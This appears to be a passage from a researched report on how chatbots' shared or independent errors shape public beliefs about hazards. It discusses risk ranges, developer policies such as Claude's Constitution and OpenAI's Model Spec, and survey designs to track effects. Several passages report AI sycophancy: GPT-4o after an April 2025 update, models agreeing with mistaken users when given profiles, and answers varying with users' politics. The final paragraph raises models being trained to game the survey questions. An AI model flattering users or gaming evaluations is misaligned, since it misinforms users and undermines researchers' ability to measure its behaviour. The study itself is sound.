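The public's average belief can still be more accurate if chatbots make independent errors, but having only a few chatbots limits the gain. With the earlier reach of 0.4 and uptake of 0.3, a 20-point error shared by every chatbot shifts the average by 2.4 points. If four equally popular chatbots made independent errors of typically 20 points, the average would typically shift by 1.2 points.

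### Whether variety spreads error

Deliberately making chatbots different could introduce errors. If every chatbot correctly attributes climate change to humans, varying that answer would make some of them wrong. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that diversity for its own sake may add incorrect or arbitrary answers. They recommend that developers aim for different mistakes rather than different answers and hold every model to the same standard of accuracy, so that models could still all agree about the cause of climate change.

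Using a variety of chatbots is a good way to limit shared error as long as it does not reduce accuracy. Suppose one shared chatbot is right about hazards 90 percent of the time, and developers could replace it with three that make independent errors but are each right only 85 percent of the time. The chance that all users get a wrong answer at once would fall from 10 percent to 0.3 percent, but on average five more users in every hundred would be misinformed. A parent asking about a vaccine would have good reason to prefer the shared chatbot, because its answer is more likely to be right.

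The reply also requires a known right answer, which the question about an AI catastrophe lacks. A chatbot could give each user a different, randomly chosen researcher's estimate. But in the model of a town, most of the narrowing came from taking any advice at all, so this would preserve little of the public's disagreement. It would also give one user an estimate of 0 and another an estimate of 70, and neither would know that experts disagree.

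### Answers that give a range

A chatbot could instead tell every user that most researchers' estimates range from 0 to 70 percent, and explain why they differ. The effect would depend on what users take from the answer. For example, two people might start at 5 and 60 percent, each with an uptake of 0.3.

| What they take from the answer | Beliefs afterwards (%) | Average | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
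| A single figure of 10 | 6.5 and 45 | 25.75 | 38.5 |
| The middle of the range, 35 | 14 and 52.5 | 33.25 | 38.5 |
| That their own estimate is defensible | 5 and 60 | 32.5 | 55 |
| The end of the range nearer their own view | 3.5 and 63 | 33.25 | 59.5 |

A range of risk estimates preserves the disagreement between them only if people remember it as a range. If they remember only the midpoint, their beliefs become as similar as if they had heard a single figure. If each person remembers only the end nearer to what they already believed, their beliefs move further apart.

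Experiments on persuasion usually record one number for each belief, so they can't show whether people remember a range. Researchers could test this directly by having some participants talk to a chatbot that gives a range and others to one that gives only the midpoint of that range. They would ask all participants for the lowest and highest values they consider plausible before the conversation, straight after it and a month later.

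Ranges could also have unwanted effects. Wu and colleagues found that hedged answers made people more likely to move away from the AI's position, although a vague "might" is less informative than a range with reasons. Kasperson and colleagues thought that disputes between experts could raise concern, so an honest account of a disagreement might frighten people. Giving equal space to the few who dispute that humans are warming the climate would make the question seem far more doubtful than it is.

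### What developers say they want

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to express exactly as much confidence as it has, even when the evidence leads it to disagree with official scientific or government positions. This could keep Claude from repeating a health agency's mistake, but could also lead it to contradict an agency that is right. Anthropic also wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and help people reason for themselves, partly to avoid making people's views more alike. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage saying that Claude should lean toward providing balanced information on political questions.

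The policy asks for balance but still allows Claude to call a claim false, and Anthropic considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. If Claude followed the policy well, it would say plainly that humans are warming the climate and would describe the disagreement about catastrophe from AI.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Two of them are directly relevant. Honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, and facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what future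 society should choose.

The new Spec also explains how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand what a user wants. That makes sense for planning a holiday, but the tests with user profiles showed that such information can make models agree with mistaken users. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the Spec's new examples for having obvious answers, which give models little guidance on difficult cases.

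These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which can differ from how the models do behave. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany complains that Anthropic gives little detail about how it uses the constitution to train Claude. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's own Spec prohibited the excessive sycophancy GPT-4o showed after its April 2025 update.

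In Timoneda's test conversations, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave climate skeptics and believers nearly the same answers, but GPT-5.5's answers about abortion varied with the user's politics. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the October revision, so its answers don't show whether the new Spec works. Even a policy of balance that companies followed perfectly could make views more alike if every chatbot presented the same two sides of a question and left out a third.

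### Surveying the models and the public together

To find out whether any of these measures works, researchers would need to track chatbots' answers and people's beliefs at the same time. They could ask the most popular chatbots a fixed set of questions about hazards every month. They should ask each chatbot every question many times, in several languages and with web search on, because that is closer to how people use chatbots. They should also weight the answers by each chatbot's number of users.

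A survey of the public would ask the same questions on the same scale. It would also ask which chatbots people use and whether they have consulted one about the hazard, since researchers would otherwise have to guess. For questions such as the chance of an AI catastrophe, researchers would also need to repeat the expert survey to tell whether the models had drifted from expert opinion or expert opinion had changed.

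The public survey would have to be fairly large. In the flood example, the average belief fell by 2.4 points and the standard deviation fell from 25 to about 22.5. Each round would need about 1,700 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change in the average. Detecting the smaller spread would take only about 700, if beliefs roughly followed a bell curve, so a survey that reported only averages would miss the change that is easier to detect. Detecting a shift of 0.6 points in the average, like the one estimated for weekly users of chatbots for news, would take about 27,000 people per round. Interviewing the same people each time would reduce these numbers, because much of the variation between people would no longer affect the comparison.

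An outbreak could change the answers to both surveys at once, but a gradual update could help researchers separate the update's effect from the outbreak's. If a company gave a new version to a randomly chosen tenth of its users first, researchers could compare those users' beliefs with everyone else's before the rest received it. When an update corrects an error, releasing it gradually leaves most users with the error for longer, but the comparison would show how much the error had affected beliefs.

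Companies might train their models to do well on the survey's questions without improving their other answers. The researchers could make this harder by changing the wording often and adding new hazards each month, but they would have to keep some questions the same to measure change over time.
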